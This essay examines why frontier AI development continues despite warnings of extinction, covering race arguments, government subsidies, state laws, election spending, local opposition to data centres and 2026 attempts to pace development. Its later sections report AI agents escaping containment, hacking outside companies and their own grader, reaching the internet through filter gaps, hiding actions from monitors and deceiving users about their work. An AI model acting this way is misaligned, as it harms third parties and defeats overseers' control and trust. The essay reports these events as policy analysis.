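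This argument assumes that a careful company doesn't speed up the others by joining in, but the record is discouraging. OpenAI's founders also meant to develop AI safely. Researchers alarmed by its pace left to start Anthropic, which became another frontier developer. Leading companies also show their rivals what works. When OpenAI released o1, its first "reasoning" model, in September 2024, it kept the method secret, but competitors learned that the approach worked. DeepSeek released a similar model four months later, as Arbel and Tokson recount.

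The argument can also appeal to several rival companies at once, although only one can be the most careful. Its defenders can fairly reply that nobody knows how the industry would look without Anthropic, and that the other companies might have moved just as fast with less safety research. The argument would be more convincing if a company said in advance how large a lead it would need to slow down, and then slowed down once it had that lead.

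### Being succeeded by AI would be no loss

Richard Sutton thinks people should not resist succession by AI. According to several reports, Google co-founder Larry Page has privately dismissed efforts to prevent extinction by AI as "speciesist" and called superintelligent AI "just the next step in evolution".

The best argument that it could be good for AI to replace humanity starts from the idea that people matter because they think, feel and care about things, and that belonging to a particular species has no value in itself. If AI systems did all this better, a future that belonged to them might be good. Being succeeded by them could then be like being outlived by one's children, which parents don't usually regard as a tragedy.

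The premise is that the successors would have lives worth living. Rendall and colleagues point out that a system can plan, compete and win without conscious experience. Humanity could therefore give way to machines for which nothing is good or bad. Even if the machines were conscious and happy, killing humans to replace them would be unlike the way children normally succeed their parents. Few people in the industry defend the idea of AI successors in public, so it probably explains little of the funding. But Alphabet's founders hold special voting shares, so Page's private opinion could have more influence than most.

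### Whether the warnings are marketing

Noema's *The Politics Of Superintelligence* argues that the people who warn most loudly about superintelligence are building it, and that their warnings draw attention away from questions about corporate accountability and workers' jobs. A warning can also work as an advertisement, because saying that a product might end the world implies that it is powerful.

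The timing gives this some support. Amodei called for a slowdown six weeks before Anthropic published its prospectus, and the company then raised a record sum. Altman's statements have also changed with his company's position. In February 2015, months before OpenAI existed, he wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. By November 2023, when OpenAI had a very popular product, he said, "I actually don't think we're all going to go extinct." A cynic would say that warning of extinction helped him attract researchers and donors but was less suited to winning customers.

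Frontier developers raise money so often that almost any warning falls close to a funding round. Altman toned down his extinction warnings as funding rounds grew larger, which doesn't fit well with the idea that such warnings attract investors. He may simply have changed his mind.

Most of the companies with the largest profits from AI play down fears about it, which is evidence against the claim that fear helps sell AI. Jensen Huang, who runs Nvidia, has said that AI is "no different than how microwaves work". In 2016 Mark Zuckerberg called fears of an AI takeover "more hysterical" than valid, and in 2018 Amazon's Jeff Bezos called them overhyped.

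A company's support for rules that would cost it money is a better test of its sincerity than its words. Amodei's call for a slowdown risked lowering the price of Anthropic's shares just before the company sold them, though it cost the company little while no government was about to act on it. OpenAI did worse in 2024, when it joined Google and Meta in opposing a California bill that would have required safety testing. Marketing may explain the timing and tone of some warnings, but not why Amodei was worried in 2013 or why people leave well-paid jobs to give the same warnings. The charge of marketing fits some claims about China better, such as Altman's pitch to the intelligence officials.

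### What persuades people

Critics also fear that extinction stories make the public care less about the harm AI does now. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read five news headlines, each with a short opening text, about either extinction, present harms such as bias and misinformation, or AI's benefits. A control group read none. ChatGPT rewrote real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that they would differ only in topic.

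The extinction headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They did not reliably reduce concern about present harms. In the second experiment, people who had read the extinction headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference that fell just short of statistical significance after correction for multiple tests. There was no such drop in the third experiment, which had 4,800 participants. Throughout, people considered present harms more likely than catastrophe.

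So the stories persuade, but only a little. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the result does not show whether such stories distract regulators and funders, who may respond differently from survey respondents.

GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* describes an older experiment that tested the race argument. Some Americans read an article in which a national security official urged heavy investment to stay ahead of China. Others read a warning from Elon Musk that an arms race could lead to a catastrophic war, or a similar warning from the physicist Stephen Hawking with an appeal to common humanity. The official's argument had no clear effect. Agreement was 27% lower among people who read Musk's warning when they were asked whether the US should invest more in military AI. Hawking's warning did not reduce agreement, although it described the same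 danger, so the Musk result may partly reflect chance or people's views of Musk.

In a poll by America's New Majority Project, by contrast, 33% of respondents wanted policies that let Americans develop AI as quickly as possible after considering the threat of China becoming the world leader in it, 14 points more than before. Because the same people answered both times, some may have noticed which answer the pollster seemed to expect. Even so, two thirds did not choose the fastest option. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety* reports that when voters had to choose in April 2026, most preferred stricter rules even if China might take the lead.

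Promises of benefits can also move opinion. In an experiment with 2,142 Americans, positive messages about AI's effect on the environment lowered support for regulation and raised support for subsidies (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025, *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*). As for warnings, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), some of whom work for campaigning organisations, argue that those about extinction have not produced lasting public action and that people worry more when they hear about jobs, relationships and mental health.

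The experiments suggest that a single message shifts some answers slightly, and no one has shown that the shift lasts. The argument for racing has not persuaded a majority to favour rapid AI development. It seems to be used mainly in Washington, where people can get anything done by attaching the word "China" to it, a specialist on China told the publication Transformer. A company that cites China when arguing for looser copyright rules presumably wanted those rules already.

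The argument that careful companies should lead may be an exception. If Coxon described his former colleagues at Anthropic accurately, some of them might not be building superintelligence if they didn't believe this argument. The experiments cannot test this, because the participants were members of the public, not the researchers, investors and officials whose decisions keep the work going.

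## What laws, public spending and campaign money show about government

A government could impose a common rule on AI developers, who cannot impose one on each other. Most Americans want AI to slow down, yet Congress has not limited how fast companies may develop it, and federal agencies help them build. Budgets, laws and campaign filings are better evidence of what governments do about AI than of why they do it, because a politician who wants growth and one who wants donations may support the same law.

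### What governments contribute

The amounts in the table are the governments' own figures. They cover different years and mix grants, loans, tax breaks and targets, so they cannot be added together.

| Government | Support | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Pentagon contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, July 2025 | Up to $200 million each |
| United States | Grants for chip factories under a 2022 law | $39 billion |
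| United States | Tax credit for chip factories, raised in July 2025 | 35% of the investment |
| United States | Purchase of about 10% of the chipmaker Intel, August 2025 | $8.9 billion |
| Virginia | Sales-tax exemption for data centres, fiscal 2023 | $928 million |
| China | Third state fund for the chip industry, 2024 | 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion) |
| China | State fund for AI companies, 2025 | 60 billion yuan (about $8 billion) |
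| European Union | Fund for very large AI computing centres, 2025 | €20 billion |
| United Kingdom | AI action plan, June 2025 | £2 billion |

American companies also gain from a July 2025 tax law that lets them deduct the full cost of new equipment in the year they buy it. A company with enough profit that buys $10 billion of servers can cut that year's tax bill by $2.1 billion. It loses the deductions it would have taken in later years, so the benefit resembles an interest-free loan.

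Other American support costs the Treasury little. The president ordered faster federal permits for large data centres in July 2025, and the Department of Energy picked four of its own sites for them. The administration has also exempted many AI parts from its broad tariffs, according to Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026). These exemptions matter because AI-related products made up 23% of US imports in 2025.

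The Gulf states contribute money and want chips in return. MGX, an AI investment firm owned by the United Arab Emirates, joined OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle in backing Stargate, a $500 billion data-centre venture that President Trump announced days into his second term. Trump has also approved sales of advanced chips to Saudi Arabia's state-backed AI company, according to Bloomberg Law's *Trump Signs Order Seeking to Limit State-Level AI Regulation*.

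Governments spend less on AI development than private companies do. China's chip fund, the largest amount in the table, will be spent over many years and equals about 6% of what four American companies planned to invest in 2026 alone. Much of the government money also goes to things other than frontier AI, such as Intel's laptop chips. Government permission matters more than government spending, because developers could replace most of these subsidies with private money but could not replace permits, grid connections or import licences.

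Government stakes in companies may still affect how officials see a slowdown in AI development. The US government now gains when Intel's shares rise. In June 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders, one of the industry's fiercest critics, proposed a sovereign wealth fund financed by a one-time tax on the stock of the largest AI companies. If the fund held those shares, it would spread the profits more widely, but it would also give the government a financial reason to want their price to keep rising.

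### How much American growth comes from AI

Gross domestic product (GDP) measures what a country produces, so imported equipment adds nothing to it directly. If a company in Ohio buys $10 million of servers made in Taiwan and pays local builders $5 million for a building to house the servers, investment rises by $15 million. Statisticians then subtract the $10 million of imports, so GDP rises by $5 million.

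The national accounts do not list AI spending separately. Economists at the Federal Reserve (2026) approximate it by adding up spending on software, data centres, power facilities and computers, then subtracting net imports of computers and parts. Their total includes office computers and power lines unrelated to AI.

Axios reports that, by this method, AI added 0.73 percentage points to growth in the first quarter of 2026, about a third of the 2.1% total. In the last quarter of 2025 it added only 0.14 points, because imports offset most of the 0.75 points that higher spending contributed. Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026) finds that, for the third quarter of 2026, investment in computers and software added about as much to growth as imports of computers and chips subtracted. That calculation excludes the construction of data centres and power stations.

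Other estimates are higher. An analysis from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis attributed about 39% of growth in the first nine months of 2025 to AI-related business spending, according to ColoradoBiz, though economists dispute the method. Oxford Economics puts the share at about one third. The report behind PYMNTS's *AI Now Responsible for a Third of US Economic Growth* (2026) also notes that households spend more when their AI shares go up, an effect the trade figures miss.

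None of these figures measures how much growth would be lost without AI. Michael Feroli of JPMorgan Chase told The Wall Street Journal that builders and electricity would then go to other uses. The National Memo's *Third-Quarter Growth Driven By AI Bubble Still Leaves Economy Vulnerable* notes that businesses in several regions cannot find construction workers, and that spending on buildings other than data centres has fallen since the start of 2025.

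A president facing an election may not care much about that distinction. If the 0.73 points had disappeared in early 2026 and nothing had replaced them, growth would have been about 1.4% instead of 2.1%. Voters would have felt the loss within months, whereas nobody can observe a fall in the chance of extinction. On 29 October, five days before the midterm elections, the first estimate of third-quarter growth was 3.4%. Trump told reporters on his way to a rally that the country was doing "unbelievably well" (Rainey, 2026, *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment*).

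This gives any government a motive to protect the boom, whatever it believes about the danger. The motive to oppose pacing AI development is weaker than the motive to oppose a ban on data centres, because companies would still need some data centres to serve existing models. But no one has measured how much construction would continue under a limit on training.

### "HOAX"

On 14 September 2026, two days after Amodei called for a slowdown, Trump wrote on his network Truth Social that AI "destroying Humanity, and all other things bad, is a HOAX". In the same post, quoted in The New Republic's *Trump Tries to Push AI Conspiracy in Order to Protect His Agenda*, he predicted that AI and data centres would be the "Greatest Economic Development Engine in History". He ended another post, quoted in Hindustan Times' *‘Will be bigger than internet’*, with "Don't kill the Golden Goose!" A day earlier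 he had written that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president.

Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, told reporters the president meant that people are "not all going to be dead in 10 years", according to Truthout's *Describing Himself as a “Hoax Buster,” Trump Dismisses Legitimate AI Concerns*. On that narrower reading, Trump rejected Coxon's deadline but not necessarily every risk.

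Trump's posts are the clearest statement of disbelief in the danger from anyone with the power to stop AI development. But they probably don't fully explain his motives, because he argued from growth and rivalry as much as from the facts about AI. Sanders thinks Trump is "mainly concerned about the economic implications of a slowdown". The New Republic points to his purchases of millions of dollars of shares in Nvidia, Microsoft and other technology companies, though these are a small part of a fortune it puts at $6.5 billion. Two weeks after the posts, he signed the White House Accord, whose voluntary commitments include outside auditors, which suggests he did not think the danger was wholly imaginary.

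### Should federal law override the states?

Since Congress has not regulated frontier AI, state legislatures have started to. AI companies and their investors mostly want a single federal law that would override, or preempt, state laws. Their best argument is that a company serving the whole country might otherwise face 50 different sets of rules. An override would not reduce safety if the federal rules were as strict as the states'. But there are no federal rules yet, so an override passed on its own would leave most of the field unregulated.

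Congress has refused at least twice to stop states from enforcing their own AI laws. In mid-2025 the House passed a ten-year moratorium on enforcing such laws as part of a budget bill, and the Senate then voted 99–1 to remove it, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order on National AI Policy Framework* (2025). In December, Republican lawmakers and officials failed to attach a similar measure to a defence bill. The 99–1 vote probably overstates how united the senators were, because those who saw that the moratorium would fail had little reason to vote to keep it.

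Trump signed an executive order on 11 December 2025 that created a task force at the Department of Justice to sue states over their AI laws. The order also directed the Commerce Department to warn those states that they would lose access to a $42 billion broadband programme, according to The Washington Times (2025). Child safety laws, some data centre laws and the states' own purchases of AI are exempt, according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Executive Order to Combat State AI Regulation*.

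A president cannot repeal a state law. ZwillGen's *Trump Executive Order Targets State AI Laws* (2025) explains that state laws stay enforceable unless a court or Congress overrides them. The White House again asked Congress to override state AI laws in March 2026, and campaign donors were still divided over the question in November.

Three large states have gone ahead with laws aimed at frontier developers:

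| State | In force from | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| California (SB 53) | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, protect whistleblowers, report serious incidents within 15 days |
| New York (RAISE Act) | January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois (SB 315) | January 2027 | Similar duties, plus a yearly independent audit from 2028 |

New York's law applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and carries a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to the trade publication The Paypers. Anthropic took in $1 million about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026. Illinois is the first state to require audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster.

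These laws show that elected officials can act against the president's wishes and over the objections of part of the industry. They may make a reckless developer easier to catch, but none of them limits how capable a model may become or how fast a company may build it. A company could therefore comply fully with SB 53 and still race to build more capable models.

### A bill to ban superintelligence

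The most far-reaching proposal in Congress is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Sanders and Representative Greg Casar of Texas introduced in September 2026. It would permanently prohibit superintelligence and pause work on other advanced AI until a new federal Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Developers would then need the department's approval before releasing a system. People who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years, and a court could dissolve their company, according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026).

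The bill would set a common rule within the United States. For other countries, it would direct the government to seek international agreements and use export controls. Sanders compares this to Ronald Reagan's nuclear treaty with the Soviet Union.

According to a summary, the bill covers any system that matches or exceeds human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. Lawyers could argue that some existing models already meet this definition.

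Several employees of AI companies endorsed Sen. Bernie Sanders's bill to ban artificial superintelligence. One of them, the Google DeepMind engineer Swante Scholz, called an existential catastrophe the "most likely outcome" of the current path. But the bill was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, which had struggled to agree on much milder rules, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

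### Money in the 2026 elections

AI companies have lobbied Congress for years. OpenAI's federal disclosures show that it spent $1.76 million on lobbying in 2024, up from $260,000 in 2023, and Meta reported about $24 million for 2024. Much larger sums went into the 2026 elections, mostly through super PACs, political committees that may raise and spend unlimited amounts as long as they do not coordinate with candidates.

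Leading the Future, founded in August 2025, supports light federal regulation that would override state laws. According to election filings reviewed for Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026), its $125 million came from donors including Brockman of OpenAI and the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. Public First supports candidates who favour stricter oversight. It and its affiliates raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic.

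Filings up to 20 October show that Leading the Future's network had spent about $34 million on congressional races and that groups wanting stronger safeguards had spent about $39 million, according to a CNBC count cited in UA.News' *AI groups spent $15 million on US congressional elections*. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* gives higher final totals of $54 million or more for Leading the Future and, by Public First's own figures, over $63 million for Public First. Meta separately set aside $65 million for state elections.

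Leading the Future backed 48 candidates for Congress, and at least 41 won. Public First backed 17, and 10 won. These results are a poor measure of influence because Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats who would have won anyway. A few contested races are more informative.

| Candidate | Money from Leading the Future or its allies | Money from groups that want stronger safeguards | Result |
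|---|---|---|---|
| Alex Bores, Democratic primary for a House seat in New York | $8.3 million against | About $15 million for | Lost, 35% to 39% |
| Darline Graham, Republican for the Senate in South Carolina | $4.8 million for | None reported | Lost |
| Jared Moskowitz, Democrat for a House seat in Florida | $310,000 for | $857,000 for his opponent | Won |
| Scott Wiener, Democrat for a House seat in California | None reported | $3 million for | Won |
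| Byron Donalds, Republican for governor of Florida | More than $2 million for | None reported | Won |

The figures for Graham and Wiener come from UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*. Wiener wrote California's AI law and Bores wrote New York's. Bores lost even though his supporters spent nearly twice as much as his opponents. Graham lost in a heavily Republican state despite millions of dollars in support. Donalds won, then supported state AI rules that his donors opposed.

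The attack on Bores also cost the network future donations. OpenAI employees objected so strongly that Brockman backed out of a second $25 million donation. Ron Conway, the network's only named Democratic donor, said in October that he would not give again.

### Few winners and many losers

The economist Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why a small group can defeat a much larger one in politics. Suppose a safety law would cost three companies $2 billion each and be worth $100 to each of 100 million people. The law is worth passing, because the public would gain $10 billion and the companies would lose $6 billion. But each company would spend $20 million to improve its chance of blocking it. A citizen who gives $20 to support the law barely changes the odds, and gets the $100 anyway if other people's donations succeed, so hardly anyone gives and the companies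 win.

If Olson's theory explained American AI policy, the industry would greatly outspend its opponents and usually get its way. It did not outspend them in 2026, though its opponents' money did not come mainly from the dispersed public either. Half of what Public First raised came from one company, Anthropic, which may hope for rules that its rivals would find harder to meet. Olson's account of who organises therefore holds up well, but his pessimistic conclusion depends on the organised interests all wanting the same thing, and in this case they were split.

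The advertising fits his theory better than the totals do. Leading the Future planned commercials about jobs and immigration that did not have to mention AI, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026). The group would have had less reason to advertise on other issues if it had expected voters to agree with it about AI. The crypto industry had used the same method successfully in 2024.

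Win rates also don't measure whether the industry's spending deters legislation. A member of Congress who watched Bores lose may decide not to introduce an AI bill, and no filing would record that decision. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, thinks members now fear angry voters more than the industry's money, but neither effect has been measured.

The industry may not need much influence to block federal regulation. A bill has to pass the House, win 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, and escape a veto, so an opponent has to succeed at only one of these stages. The same requirements have hurt the companies when they sought preemption, a federal override of state laws.

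### Where residents can say no

In local government, the advantage shifts from companies to their opponents. A company that wants to build a data centre usually needs permission from a council or county board, so a single refusal can stop the project.

| Period | Projects | Planned investment | What the figures count |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of 2025 | Not given | About $156 billion | Blocked or delayed |
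| January–March 2026 | 75 | About $130 billion | Blocked or delayed |
| April–June 2026 | 45 | $68 billion | Blocked or delayed |
| July–September 2026 | 16 | $64 billion | Cancelled |

The first three rows come from Data Center Watch, a project of 10a Labs. PYMNTS's *Community Resistance Emerges as Major Obstacle to US Data Center Expansion* (2026) gives the total for 2025, Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026) gives the first-quarter figure, and TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026) gives the second-quarter figure. The last row is a separate count by Relae that excludes delays, so the drop from 45 to 16 does not mean that opposition faded. Relae counted only seven cancellations in the same quarter of 2025.

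*Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026) reports that local governments formally rejected seven of Relae's 16 projects and stopped four with zoning bans, while developers withdrew the other five. The dollar figures are less reliable than the number of projects. Analysts at Bernstein consider only about 35% of the planned American projects credible, according to *America's $10 trillion AI data centre boom faces delays* (Hindustan Times, 2026), so some of the blocked investment would never have happened.

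Residents object to the electricity, water and land that data centres use, and to the power lines and substations built to serve them. By mid-2026 Data Center Watch had found 843 opposition groups, in every state except Hawaii. Olson's theory also predicts this opposition. The few hundred households near a site each stand to lose a lot, can easily meet, and may decide the outcome through their efforts, whereas the danger of extinction is spread over eight billion people.

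Tax revenue does not always win local support for data centres. Loudoun County, Virginia, has about 233 data-centre buildings, and taxes on them funded roughly 39% of its budget in fiscal 2026. Amazon bought a former university campus there for $427 million and planned four more buildings. After residents protested, it agreed in October never to build data centres on the land and to give the county 25 acres and $5 million, according to Freedom Bunker's *Data Center Alley Goes Dark* (2026). The county gave up relatively little revenue, since at the average tax per building, four more would have added under 1% to its budget.

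The refusals have not stopped the boom in data centre construction. Satellite images analysed for Cleanview's *Data Center Construction Just Slowed for the First Time* (2026) show that developers started 28% less capacity in the third quarter than in the second, but October was the second-biggest month on record. Data centres under construction will need 58 gigawatts of power, nearly as much as all those already running. A company refused in one county can often build in another. Nine states, with 41% of planned capacity, now have a governor or governor-elect who has promised or imposed a pause, which would make it harder to find another site if the promises were kept.

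### Perhaps governments are giving voters what they want

Voters rank the economy far above AI, and most want to stay ahead of China. An official could reasonably conclude that they would punish a recession or a Chinese lead more than fast AI development. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said "It is pass/fail versus China" when Trump signed the order against state AI laws.

This reading explains support for data centres and chip factories fairly well, and also why politicians acted once AI became a bigger issue. In September 2026 the governors of Maryland and California, both possible candidates for president in 2028, announced steps on AI regulation within about a week of each other. They would have had no reason to hurry if they answered only to donors.

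It explains the lack of federal safety standards much less well. Independent testing would cost a small fraction of what companies spend on computing power and would barely affect growth. Large majorities favour it even if it slows development. Yet Congress has not required it, and the president has focused on removing the rules that states had passed. If the government were simply following its voters, it would have kept the data centres and also required testing.

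This kind of inaction does not require corruption, because there are so many ways to block a law that a policy most people mildly want can fail for years if a few people strongly oppose it. The new Congress will include Wiener and Manny Rutinel, who wrote Colorado's AI law, and many members who campaigned against the technology industry. A bill that required independent tests but did not limit the pace of development would be a better test of the two readings than the Sanders bill, because voters' wish for growth would give members little reason to reject it.

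## What happened when people tried to slow development

If competition keeps AI development going, we would expect appeals for a voluntary slowdown to fail, developers to offer to slow down if their rivals do, and a company that slows down alone to speed up again soon. Campaigners, employees, chief executives and governments have all tried to slow development since 2023, so we can compare the results with these predictions.

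### Three public appeals

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. More than 30,000 people eventually signed it. They wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the companies refused, but they could not compel anyone. No frontier developer announced a pause. Google said in May that it was training Gemini, its answer to GPT-4. Musk, who had signed, registered his own AI company, xAI, the same month the letter was published. Altman said in April that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time, so the company met the letter's terms for a while without changing its plans.

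Competition would explain this, but a company that thought the pause was pointless would have carried on even without rivals. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) still argues that slowing down made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous ones. He compares trying to do so to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

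The same institute published the Statement on Superintelligence in October 2025. Its signers want a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. They set no end date and did not say who would judge whether these conditions are met. Neither condition is met, according to the surveys of AI researchers and the American public. No government has adopted the ban. Since only governments could have imposed it, their inaction is better evidence of weak public control than of competition.

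The third appeal came from inside the industry. On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that two of its test models had escaped and hacked another company, more than 1,000 employees of frontier developers published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The signers included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI laboratory. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools" for pacing AI development, and said that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Leo Gao of OpenAI added in a personal comment that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally".

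In the letter, the employees give the competition explanation for their own behavior. But they risked little by signing. As thezvi points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, they asked for preparations to slow down later and did not call for a change of pace now. That meant people who thought it was too early to slow down could also sign. OpenAI replied that the world would need to pace AI "at some point in the future", according to Reuters' *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks*. Three weeks later, OpenAI had paused some of its own training.

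### "We Must Pace the Frontier"

Amodei published his essay on 12 September, four days after Coxon resigned. He gave two reasons for changing his mind about slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer because it was helping to build its successors. The second was the July incident, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets unrelated to their task, including the AI company Hugging Face, and tried to hack the system that graded them. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a similar swarm could take over much of the internet.

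He proposed three steps:

| Step | Who has to act | Does it limit speed? | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators work inside each company, with access like an employee's | Each company, alone if necessary | No | Under way at Anthropic, promised by OpenAI |
| Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress | The companies, with government help | Yes | Voluntary audits, no limit |
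| Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones | The United States, China and others | Possibly | A US–China hotline for reporting incidents, no limit |

Anthropic committed itself only to the first step. Evaluators would get desks, badges and company laptops, and would check whether the company kept its safety promises during and after training. Amodei cited banking as a precedent, since government supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's own staff. Having evaluators inside the company would make a later agreement easier to enforce, because rivals could find out whether Anthropic was cheating. But the evaluators would not themselves slow development, and Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

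For the third step, Amodei listed several possible agreements, from easiest to hardest, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). Governments could ban a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. They could agree to test models before release. The hardest agreement would limit how fast AI systems can improve themselves. Amodei argued that a country would give up little strategic advantage by going from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast", much as Cold War missile treaties left each side able to deter the other.

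Dario Amodei's rivals responded to his call for slower AI development within hours. Altman agreed that the industry should pace frontier AI development and promised to let in evaluators too, and Musk wrote that "Dario is right". Demis Hassabis, who co-founded Google DeepMind, called the direction correct but said the details needed work, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call*. Musk nonetheless thought research was unlikely to slow, though companies could keep new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

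Governments were less receptive to the call to slow down. Trump refused and said that "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. China said the call came from a "Cold War playbook", and the state newspaper Global Times described it as a way to hold back Chinese AI and keep American dominance. That suspicion arose easily because Amodei also wants tighter limits on selling chips to China.

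The competition explanation fits these events well. The chief executives offered to slow down together, and the only step any of them promised to take alone was one that would not make them fall behind their competitors. The same facts also fit the view that they are mainly after profit.

### What the companies did next

Anthropic released its new Opus model on 22 September, ten days after the essay and two days into a training pause at OpenAI, its closest rival. Amodei had exempted ordinary progress from the start, so the release broke no promise. Anthropic must have prepared the release long before and may not have known about the pause, so the timing is weak evidence of whether it would slow down if OpenAI stopped for longer.

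OpenAI's conduct fits the competition explanation less well. It had already slowed down in August, before Amodei asked anyone to. It stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it was preparing for release and put its largest planned training run on hold, according to EdexLive's *OpenAI pauses some frontier AI training as model capabilities accelerate*. Altman said the models' capabilities had begun to outpace the company's ability to keep them safe.

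The second pause followed an incident on 20 September. While trying to identify a person mentioned in a blog, an internal model found a gap in OpenAI's network filters that let it question an outside chatbot. Monitoring software flagged this within 15 minutes and an employee started a review three minutes later, but the run continued for about two and a half hours because an automatic shutdown had failed. Exame's *OpenAI reforça isolamento de IAs após acesso indevido à internet* (2026) gives these details. OpenAI then stopped reinforcement learning on its frontier models and stopped using them internally. During the pause, it had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research systems, and they found ways to reach the live internet. OpenAI patched these holes and resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after stopping, according to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after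 11-day pause over security concerns*.

On 28 September, while that pause was still on, OpenAI also held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had meant to release in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns*). Astra worked more persistently than its predecessor but did worse on alignment tests and deceived users more often about what it had done. The Wall Street Journal described this as a rare case of a major developer calling off a release over safety, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Shelves New Model Due to Safety Worries* (2026).

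These decisions delayed OpenAI while its rivals were free to continue, and a company that thought only about winning would not have accepted that. But the two training pauses lasted only 25 days in total, whereas in Gan's model a common rule would add more than four years to the takeoff period. The held-back model had a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, by mid-November, when Epoch AI published test results for it.

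OpenAI also had commercial reasons to pause. By October it had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, and few businesses will use an agent that might hack their suppliers. OpenAI may have paused to fix its agents while still planning to sell as many as before. That kind of caution would last only until the known faults were fixed.

Outsiders could not tell that OpenAI's pause had ended until 23 October, when the company disclosed that it had been training again for three weeks, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). A rival that had agreed to pause for as long as OpenAI did would have paused 22 days longer than necessary. The day before the disclosure, the evaluators METR and Redwood Research had reported flaws in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds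 of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified this.

The postponed share sale is weaker evidence of restraint than it looks. On 12 September Altman told Fortune that 2026 would be an "ill-advised moment" to sell shares to the public, and that it was unacceptable to take something like a 10% chance of killing everybody by the end of the decade. A company without public shareholders is under less pressure to report growth every quarter. But The New York Times had reported in June that OpenAI was thinking of waiting until 2027, and Financial Express' *Sam Altman calls 2026 an ‘ill-advised moment’ for OpenAI IPO, eyes 2027* (2026) reports that OpenAI's finance chief told staff in August that it would be a public company that year.

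The delay did not leave OpenAI short of money. It had raised $122 billion in March, and by the end of September it was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion more from private investors. Basu (2026) writes in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that on the same day OpenAI announced a range of products designed to make AI more independent, and The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had brushed aside safety warnings months before the hacks.

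### The antitrust obstacle

In the same Fortune interview, Altman said that the leading companies might be close to announcing an agreement to slow down. American law makes such an agreement risky. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids competitors to make deals that restrain trade, and agreeing to produce less is a standard example. A company can be fined up to $100 million, and an executive can go to prison for up to ten years. A developer can legally decide on its own to train more slowly, but developers that agree with each other on a pace may be breaking the law.

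Good intentions may not protect an agreement between competitors from antitrust law. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had forbidden its members to compete on price. The society argued that engineers who underbid each other would do shoddy work and endanger the public. The court answered that Congress had already decided in favour of competition, and that a trade body could not override that decision on the grounds that competition was dangerous. AI developers who agreed to slow down for safety's sake would be making a similar argument, though courts treat some joint safety standards more leniently.

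Amodei wants antitrust exemptions that would let companies coordinate in specific areas. Altman says OpenAI does not need to wait for an exemption before working on safety. Both are right, because a company can admit outside evaluators, delay a release or publish its safety methods on its own, but it cannot negotiate a limit on everyone's training without legal risk.

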